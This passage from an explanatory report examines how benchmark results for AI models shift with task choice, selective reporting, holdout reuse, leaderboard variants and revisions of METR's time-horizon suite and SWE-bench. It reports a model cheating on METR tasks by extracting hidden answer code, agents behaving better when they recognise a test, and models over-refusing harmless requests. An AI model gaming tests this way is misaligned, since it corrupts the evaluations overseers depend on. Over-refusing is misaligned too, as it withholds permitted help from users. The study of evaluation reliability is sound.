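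The bound covers only the distribution from which the trials came. If a tester draws notes at random from those that real customers attach to refund requests, the bound applies to those customers as long as their behaviour doesn't change, but not to attackers, who search for whatever works. If one note in 10,000 gets a forbidden refund, a tester who tries 300 random notes will probably see no failures and can truthfully report a rate below 1%. An attacker who finds a note that works can send it every time. If the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests.

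Removing failed tests also invalidates the upper bound on the failure rate. The refund agent failed 3 of 20 tests with planted notes, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 34%. Without those three tests, the upper bound would appear to be 16%.

### Choosing the best five families

For a capability score, choosing the tasks can reverse a comparison even when every result is genuine. Suppose the model that scored 50% on the ten families had these pass rates, in per cent:

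20, 30, 35, 45, 50, 50, 55, 65, 70, 80.

A rival model passes 55% of the tasks in every family, so it beats the first model on the full suite, 55% to 50%. But if the first model's developer publishes only the five families where that model does best, it averages 64% and the rival loses by nine points. A competitor who picked the first model's five worst families could report that it passes 36%.

There are 252 ways to choose five families out of ten. The first model is ahead in 48 of them, the rival is ahead in 194, and the two tie in 10. Choosing five families at random would therefore put the wrong model ahead about 19% of the time, and the standard error is meant to reflect that kind of chance error. A developer who sees the results before choosing the families can put the wrong model ahead every time. The published 64% would still have the same sort of error bar as an honest result, because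 the formula doesn't account for how the developer chose the families.

### The best of ten attempts

A developer can also keep every task and choose which results to report. Suppose it tests a model with ten different prompts, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and reports the best score. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 3.5 points, the best score will be about 55% on average, and the developer may believe it found a better prompt. Trying a hundred prompts would raise the expected gain to 2.5 standard errors.

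Variants that take the same tasks are all affected by which tasks were drawn, so the relevant error includes only what differs between them. If the same tasks are hard for all ten and their scores differ only by chance from run to run, the relevant error for the 200 tasks is 2.0 points, and the expected gain is about 3 points. That can still change the order of a close leaderboard, and Messing cites evidence that developers have gained from private testing of this kind. In Messing's analysis, spreading an evaluation over well-chosen prompts and judges reduced the room for such gaming by roughly 43%. A simpler check is to run the winning variant on fresh tasks, where its expected score is 50% because the luck in its first score doesn't carry over.

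### How a hidden test set leaks

Keeping the answers secret doesn't stop this if developers can submit repeatedly. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions where teams submit yes-or-no answers and see only their score. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, about half of which score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those sets and takes their majority answer to each question, which combines their small advantages into a larger one. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions against 4,000 hidden answers would produce majority answers that score about 57%. The attacker would still score 50% on new questions, having learned nothing about the subject.

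Honest developers can do something similar by accident when they change a prompt, check the score, and keep the change if the score went up. Some changes really help, while others only happen to suit the tasks in the test set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout set can inflate the score on it. They generated random data in which no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They then simulated an analyst who used a training set of 10,000 cases and a holdout set of the same size to choose 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels in both. Predictions from those variables scored over 63% on the holdout set, which was supposed to be an independent check.

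Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout set. She submits a method, and the algorithm compares its scores on the training and holdout sets. If the scores are close, it returns only the training score, so she learns almost nothing new about the holdout set. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. In the experiment, this prevented the false 63%. The proof assumes that the holdout cases are independent random draws from the population of interest, that the analyst can access them only through the algorithm, and that the budget hasn't run out.

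The proof also requires far more cases than most agent suites have. The required number grows in proportion to ln(m/β)/τ², where m is the number of questions the analyst asks, τ is the largest error she will accept and β is the chance of exceeding it. For 100 questions, an error of five percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this comes to about 3,000, before multiplying by a term for the budget and a large constant. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than the proof requires. Those settings worked well there, but the proof's guarantee doesn't cover them.

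Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm is simpler and suits leaderboards better. A competition that uses it announces a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a team can see at most about 100 improvements however many times it submits, so little information leaks out. For k submissions and n hidden cases, the error in the team's best score is at most of the order of

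(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the attack can produce an error that grows like √(k/n). No scoring method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n).

The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. It too assumes that the hidden cases are independent random draws. If the organisers run the Ladder separately for each team, the guarantee also assumes that nobody enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The guarantee is weak for small suites. With 100 submissions and 100 tasks, the expression above is about 0.45, so the guarantee allows errors of tens of points.

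Blum and Hardt also suggest a possible reason why reusing a test set sometimes does little damage. Researchers who use it only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than their previous best are already doing roughly what the Ladder requires.

Both algorithms keep a test score close to the true rate in the population that the hidden cases came from. If that population contains only easy tasks, the score will measure only how well the model does on easy tasks. Both algorithms also require someone other than the developer to hold the hidden cases, so they don't help with a suite that developers download and run themselves.

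### Combining many tasks into one ranking

A suite that covers a broad domain needs varied tasks, but variety makes its overall ranking of models less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks. Others rank the models on each task and combine the rankings, and these are subject to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting.

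Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place across five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A comes first, with an average place of 1.4 against 1.6. Then a third model, C, is added, which does worse than B on every task but beats A on the two that A lost. A's places become 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, which average 1.8. B's places stay the same, so B now leads with 1.6, even though neither A nor B has changed and C comes last.

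Arrow's theorem limits how a suite can combine its tasks' rankings of models into one overall ranking. A reasonable rule should put one model above another if every task does, and its ordering of two models should depend only on how the tasks order those two. If there are at least three models and the tasks may rank them in any order, the only rules that meet both conditions let a single task decide the overall ranking, which defeats the purpose of having many tasks.

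Averaging the scores avoids this difficulty, because adding C doesn't change the averages of A and B. But the result depends on the scale of each score. If one family gives partial credit and its scores all fall between 60 and 70, while another family's range from 0 to 100, the second will influence the ranking much more. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) also raises the concern that, with averages, a model that does poorly on any one task may have little chance overall, even if it is the best choice for someone who doesn't need that task.

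Zhang and Hardt measured how much the ranking of models differs between tasks in existing benchmarks, which they call diversity, and how much the overall ranking moves after changes that shouldn't matter. These include adding weak models and making harmless changes to the metric, according to *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from their research group, Social Foundations of Computation. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were more sensitive to such changes.

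The developer could reverse the comparison because its model beat the rival on some of the ten families and lost on others. If the rival had been ahead on every family, no choice of families could have changed the order. But if the families always agreed on which model was better, testing all ten would add little to testing one. A suite varied enough to represent software repair therefore gives its users more opportunity to select the families that suit them. Publishing the result for each family removes much of that opportunity and lets the bank look first at the families most like its own code.

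## Surveys and experiments on how the choice of tasks changes results

A developer who sees the results before choosing the task families can reverse a comparison between two models. How often this happens depends on how much freedom real benchmarks give developers and how they use it. Researchers have studied both by reading benchmark papers, counting what companies report, and running the same models on different sets of tasks.

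### How benchmark makers pick tasks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They started from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut those to 522, and human reviewers chose the final 445. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering the phenomenon it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from it. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer a word problem, and the scoring checks for an exact match with the right answer.

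About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so some 59% of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none. Without an agreed definition, readers have to infer what "reasoning" or "harmlessness" means from the tasks, so the people who picked the tasks also decided much of the meaning.

The reviewers also recorded how the makers chose their tasks. Many used more than one method.

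| Method | Used at least partly | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: map out the kinds of task, then pick from each | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keep whatever meets stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take data that is already to hand | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define the whole set of tasks, then draw by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The usual error bars assume that tasks were sampled at random, but only 7% of the benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling. For most of the others, it is hard to say what population of tasks a score of 70% describes. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

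About 43% of the benchmarks reused tasks from earlier benchmarks and 38% took them from human exams or other existing sources, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues point out that reused tasks keep features that their original writers chose for other reasons. For example, students take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well the model handles large numbers.

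These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer coded a random 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some that developers often quote. It records how people built their benchmarks but doesn't measure how much that affected the scores.

### Plenty of Python and very little Go

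A benchmark's tasks can also cover less than its name implies. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for about 70,000 test items from more than 20 suites. The user enters a use, such as "solving puzzles", and a language model writes a few sample questions for it. The tool finds the items most similar to these questions, and another model call discards those that are plainly off-topic.

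The researchers then searched for one broad skill while changing a single detail. For items about writing a function in Python, a language model judged 87% of the results fully relevant, compared with 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. Creative writing varied less, from 76% for fantasy stories to 52% for historical fiction. If the bank's payments code is written in Go, a high "coding" score on these suites is mostly evidence about other languages.

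The percentages describe what the search returned, so they don't mean that 87% of all coding items are in Python. An ordinary keyword search showed the same pattern, which suggests that the gaps are in the benchmarks rather than in the tool. However, the model that judged relevance may rate results too highly. Ten practitioners made 4,260 judgments to check it. Their average rating was close to the model's on most kinds of query, but on one set of queries it was 0.58, compared with the model's 0.88.

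The choice of items also affected rankings. The researchers compared eight models on established benchmarks and on items that the tool found for the same use. The two rankings agreed well for some uses and partly reversed for others. On questions about Hinduism, models that led on a multiple-choice test came nearly last when they had to complete a passage. Both sets of items covered the right subject but tested different skills.

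### Safety benchmarks with the same label

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such disagreements on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. After dropping eight that had formatting problems or barely distinguished between the models, they checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in the same order.

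Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly correlated with one another. Reasoning benchmarks correlated about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with one another, so the two labels may not mark separate abilities. Safety benchmarks were much less consistent. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks with the same label was often near zero or negative. A developer who wants to call a model "less biased" than a rival's may therefore be able to choose a benchmark that supports the claim when others don't.

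Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, seems to measure something other than bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model with poor reading comprehension. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks better than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

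Two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free-form answers graded by a language model, than if they shared a subject label. In one regression, the effect of format was about twice that of the label. In another, which classified format only as model-graded or not, the label had no detectable effect.

The choice of refusal benchmark can change which models look safe. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, while others test for over-refusal, which is refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, so the maker of a cautious model and the maker of a permissive one can each truthfully report a good safety score. Readers therefore need a model's scores on both kinds of benchmark.

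The safety benchmarks could agree weakly without being bad, because "bias" may cover several separate things and tests of different ones needn't agree. The strong agreement among capability benchmarks may partly reflect the wide range of model sizes, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Almost any test will put a very large model above a very small one, but buyers usually choose between models much closer in size.

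### What developers put in their announcements

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% were used by only one developer, and 39% appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most common in about a quarter. Someone comparing two new models will often find few scores that both developers reported.

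Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways, which can change what a score seems to support even when the tasks stay the same. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

The same problem makes it hard to compare models from different countries. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists among the obstacles that there is no common set of benchmarks and that Indian and global developers choose to report different ones.

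These counts can't show how many scores developers left out because the scores were bad. If an announcement omits a benchmark, the developer may have run it and disliked the result, run it and published the result elsewhere, or never run it. Baack and colleagues read announcements and blog posts, but not the longer technical documents that often accompany them. Some of the variety also has reasons other than hiding bad scores. During 2025, developers shifted from mathematics and coding towards agents that plan and use tools, which required new benchmarks.

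*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of selective reporting in benchmark scores and found little evidence of it. The paper places models and benchmarks on a common capability scale. If developers train for the benchmarks they report, or report only the flattering ones, models should look more capable on those than on others. The paper compared nine benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported with ten that none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

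That is real evidence that reported benchmarks are not badly inflated as a group. But the test would probably miss a more ordinary kind of selection, in which each developer quotes the benchmarks where its own model happens to beat its rivals. The test counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever used it. Since different developers would favour different benchmarks, much of the effect could cancel out in the average.

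### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented dispute about selective disclosure concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 20 points wins about 53%.

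*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million Chatbot Arena contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It also used a sample of live contests from January to March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under false names. It found 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. A company could test many variants and publish the score of only one.

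The researchers couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they don't know how much Meta or Google gained. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation and an experiment on the site. The paper's figures for the simulation are hard to reconcile, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In the experiment, they submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

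LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulated gain depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also noted that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping margins of error. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

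LMArena is right about the fresh votes, since luck doesn't carry over to them. Its point about overlapping margins is weaker. The overlap means the 17-point gap could easily be chance, but someone who publishes the better of two scores benefits from that chance. With margins as wide as in the experiment, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average, until new votes corrected it.

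Real differences between variants don't disappear with more votes, so a version that writes in a style voters like will keep its lead. The operators see this as a benefit, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That seems fair when the developer releases the version it tested and claims only that people on the site prefer its answers. It is less fair when readers take the score as a measure of general ability, or when rivals have not made the same number of attempts.

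Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from LMArena's site, then tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in a similar style. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with none of the site's data to 49.9% when that data made up 70% of the training mixture, while other tests showed little benefit. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The result does show that training on one source of questions can greatly raise a model's score on similar questions without much improvement elsewhere.

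The researchers had an interest in the outcome. Several worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models and thought the site showed them to voters too rarely. The operators were defending their own site, but they promised that if a provider tests more than ten variants at once, they will mark its score as provisional until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes.

### Building the same test twice

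Experimenters can learn more than auditors about the effect of task choice, because they can change the tasks while keeping the models fixed. For example, they can build a new version of a benchmark using the original procedure and check whether it gives the same results.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues (2019) made a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Like the original makers, they collected photographs from the same website and paid people to check whether each one matched its category. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. However, the models' ranking hardly changed, and those with higher scores on the old test had an even larger lead on the new one.

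The newest models did not lose the most points, which is evidence against the common fear that years of work on one test set had produced models that suited only that test. The researchers thought the new photographs were slightly harder. They made two more versions from the same pool of candidates by choosing photographs on which more of the checkers agreed. One lowered the average score by only about 3 points, and the other, with the clearest photographs, raised it by about 2. Changing how much agreement was required, which sounds like a detail of quality control, therefore moved the score by about 14 points.

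Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the original drop to that rule. Each photograph's agreement score was a noisy estimate from a small number of checkers, so the attempt to match the old test's level of agreement let in harder photographs and produced a different test from the one it was meant to replicate. After they corrected for this, under 4 of the nearly 12 points remained unexplained.

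Language models can also do well on an old test by memorising its text. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems meant to match GSM8K in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. These models also tended to reproduce the wording of GSM8K problems more readily, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Bean and colleagues, who use GSM8K as a worked example, still consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, though they think leaked problems have probably raised scores over the years.

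Competitions supply new problems without the need to imitate an old set. MathArena, a project Mislav Balunović and colleagues described in 2025, tests models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems come out. It found strong signs that models had already seen the 2024 AIME problems, though the best models also did well on new and harder contests. AIME 2024 was still the fifth most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements, by Baack and colleagues' measure.

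In these experiments, rankings were more stable than scores. An old benchmark is therefore more reliable for judging which of two models is better than for predicting how often a model will succeed, unless one model has memorised the test and the other hasn't.

### Making almost any forecaster look good

Rankings are less stable when the kind of data changes as well. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much better someone could make a forecasting method look by deliberately choosing the datasets. They took 13 methods for predicting series such as monthly tourist numbers or daily road traffic, ranging from simple statistical methods to neural networks. They ran each method on 13 standard datasets, then looked for the selection of datasets that made it look best.

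Papers on forecasting usually report results on three to six datasets. One study of 13 forecasting methods found that researchers free to choose any four datasets could present 6 of the methods as the best and 10 as among the top three. With three datasets, 12 methods could be placed in the top three, and with six datasets, 10 still could. The risk of wrongly naming a method as the best fell by about 40% when the number of datasets doubled from three to six.

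A report can make a method look better than it is by including only favorable datasets, even if every score is true. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately worthless method, which discards the first quarter of two series before measuring how similar they are. Across the whole archive, the method was no improvement on the ordinary measure, as expected. The paper then presents a mock report on 20 datasets, picked because the method happened to do better on them, in which it looks like a clear advance.

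Methods with uneven results gain the most from a favorable choice of datasets. Informer, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last, yet a selection of up to five datasets could still put it first. ETS, an exponential smoothing method, ranked consistently well, with one bad result.

The ImageNet ranking held on the new photographs because they came from the same source and required the same skill. Hourly electrical measurements and yearly economic figures differ much more, and a forecasting method can work well on one but not the other. Software repair may be more like forecasting, since a suite could draw its tasks from web programs, database services or compilers.

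This experiment shows what someone could do by cherry-picking datasets, so the 46% is not an estimate of the share of published methods that owe their success to it. Roque and colleagues also use the term broadly, to include people who choose an unrepresentative set by accident. The reader sees the same four datasets and the same misleading result whether the choice was deliberate or accidental.

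### Do economic benchmarks measure anything of their own?

Which benchmarks a developer leaves out hardly matters if they all measure the same thing. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined this question for benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. It used a leaderboard published in July 2026 by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, which covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval, which uses professional tasks; Terminal-Bench, in which agents work at a computer's command line; and two that simulate customer service. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

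Zhu's first test used factor analysis, which searches for a small number of hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. If economic work were a separate ability, the four economic benchmarks should share a factor of their own, but they didn't under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. One general factor dominated, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on it.

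In the second test, Zhu predicted each economic benchmark's scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Summarising them with three factors explained 81%, an improvement larger than chance would easily produce, so a single average missed some of the information in the scores. This advantage held for linear models, which predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

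Zhu presents this as a disagreement between two accepted tests of validity and recommends that benchmark makers run both. The two results can both be right, because the first test requires a much larger effect than the second, especially with only 96 rows of data. The improved predictions show that the 12 benchmarks together measure more than one thing, but they give no special reason to think that "economic ability" is one of them. Using three factors improved the predictions for the other eight benchmarks by at least as much, and the predictors for each economic benchmark included the other three economic benchmarks.

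The 77% is partly reassuring for someone reading a leaderboard. A developer usually can't hide a generally weak model by omitting one of these benchmarks, because the weakness shows in the other scores. But much of that predictability comes from comparing older models with newer ones. Release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variation. A bank choosing between two models from the same month can't rely on that trend, and the remaining differences may depend much more on which benchmark it looks at.

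### Motives and untested work

The surveys and experiments both show that small decisions about tasks can change a result, and that benchmark papers often give readers too little information to judge those decisions. They provide much less evidence about why people made the decisions. A developer that reports four benchmarks out of twelve may be hiding eight bad results, or may have had only a week to prepare the launch and used the tests it already knew.

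In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team used different models for different benchmarks, which would mean that the scores did not all come from one model. Branford and Kraft treat this as a warning sign, but they accept that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

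Neither kind of study can show how models perform on work that nobody has tested. Recht and colleagues compared one set of photographs with another, and Zhu predicted leaderboard scores from other leaderboard scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations miss risks that arise when people use AI in new domains or for novel tasks, because test conditions differ from real use. Two suites can also agree because they leave out the same things. If both rank the models alike but neither contains old banking software, a bank can learn very little from that agreement about how the models would handle its payments code.

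## Case reports of capability suites that were revised or replaced

Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce ImageNet's test set and ended up with a harder one. Makers of AI benchmarks often change their tests deliberately, because some tasks turn out to be broken or because models now pass nearly all of them. They tend to keep the old name, and readers plot the new scores on the same chart as the old ones. But the new scores may not measure the same thing.

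### A day's work in METR's hours

The claim that a model can do a day's software work usually comes from METR's time horizon, first published in March 2025. METR measured it with 170 tasks. 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. 7 were day-long research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench suite. METR wrote the other 66, which were very short tasks such as guessing which of several files contains a password.

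METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. It then runs the model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

Here t is the task's length, measured as the time it takes people, and p is the model's chance of success. A higher α means the model does better at every length, while β determines how much its odds of success fall each time the length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β).

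Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The curve predicts that it will succeed in 77% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 35% at four-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. A developer could advertise the two-hour figure, while a cautious customer could use the same results to plan on 24 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several ways to misread a time horizon. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the model can do any intellectual work that takes a person two hours, because the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and an engineer who already knew the code would often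 be quicker. A program can grade the tasks, which is not true of much real work.

At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An eight-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds in about half of its attempts at self-contained, automatically graded tasks that take a capable newcomer a working day, which is a narrower claim than "it can do a day's work".

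Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that even this was too generous a headline. METR had rated its original tasks for messiness, meaning features that make them more like real work. On the messier half of the tasks that take people at least a minute, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Those models are now old, but better models don't resolve an objection about which tasks should count.

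### How GPT-5's horizon grew by half

In January 2026 METR changed the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 73 added tasks, 15 removed ones and 53 with new descriptions or new human times, for a total of 228. Only 102 of these, fewer than half, came through from the old suite unaltered. METR also moved to different software for running the tests. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, including these:

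| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and chance, and less to the new software. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, which were very wide. For GPT-5, the old 95% interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

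Progress also looked faster because the older models' estimated horizons fell and the newer models' rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. Extrapolating over a year gives 4.6-fold growth in horizons on the old suite and 6.9-fold on the new one.

METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better suite. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the quantity as the time humans need for tasks that a model solves with probability one half, where the tasks come from a distribution 𝒟. If 𝒟 changes, so does the quantity, so horizons of 2 hours 18 minutes and 3 hours 34 minutes can both be right for GPT-5.

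METR's revision was still fairly honest. METR removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could easily cheat on them, and a reviewer could check for most of these problems without knowing a model's score. It also kept the old estimates public and ran the same models on both suites, so readers can see how much the revision changed the estimates.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people is less reliable than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian find that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily at greater lengths. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. This problem is worst for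 long tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the revised suite that take eight hours or more.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through to the final estimates. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better evidence for how fast models are improving than for how many hours of work a given model can do. Even the growth rate could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

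A small number of tasks can also tempt developers to train for them. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks, and the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could have raised its model's horizon considerably by training on the same topics, perhaps without thinking of METR.

### Running out of long tasks

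By February 2026 the best models were passing most of the revised suite too, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it nearly saturated. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts.

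Suppose that in 20 attempts a model succeeds honestly 12 times, cheats 4 times and fails 4 times. Its success rate is 60% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 75% if she discards the attempts where it cheated, and 80% if she counts them as successes. The 60% figure is the right one for a customer who wants honest repairs from the model as it is. The 75% figure is closer to an estimate of what the model could do if it never cheated, which may matter more to someone worried about dangerous abilities.

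*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states METR's position by November 2026 in its title, and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new evaluations, which METR's staff scored and found useless. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

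These tasks are closer to what people want to know about AI research, but they also widen the target domain. The 2025 claim covered software tasks that a program could grade. Adding research judgment makes it a new claim, and a model could look worse under it without having lost any ability.

### SWE-bench and the tests that rejected good repairs

SWE-bench began in 2023 as a collection of past problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of a GitHub issue and the code from before somebody fixed the issue. It passes if its repair makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking others. The model doesn't see the tests, which came with the original human fix.

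OpenAI found that some SWE-bench tasks were unfair and made models look weaker than they were. This was also a safety problem because the company used software-engineering ability when deciding how risky a model's autonomy was, as *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people checking each, and filtered out those with vague descriptions or unreasonable tests. In August 2024, OpenAI released a set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified and reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it, compared with 16% of the original set. The model was the same, but the new score covered only issues that reviewers had found clear and fairly graded, while working engineers also get many unclear ones.

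On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its own task set, and asked other developers to do the same. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Often the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In other tasks, the tests check for extra features. For example, one original fix dealt with three separate issues and its tests cover all three, but the description given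 to the model mentions only one.

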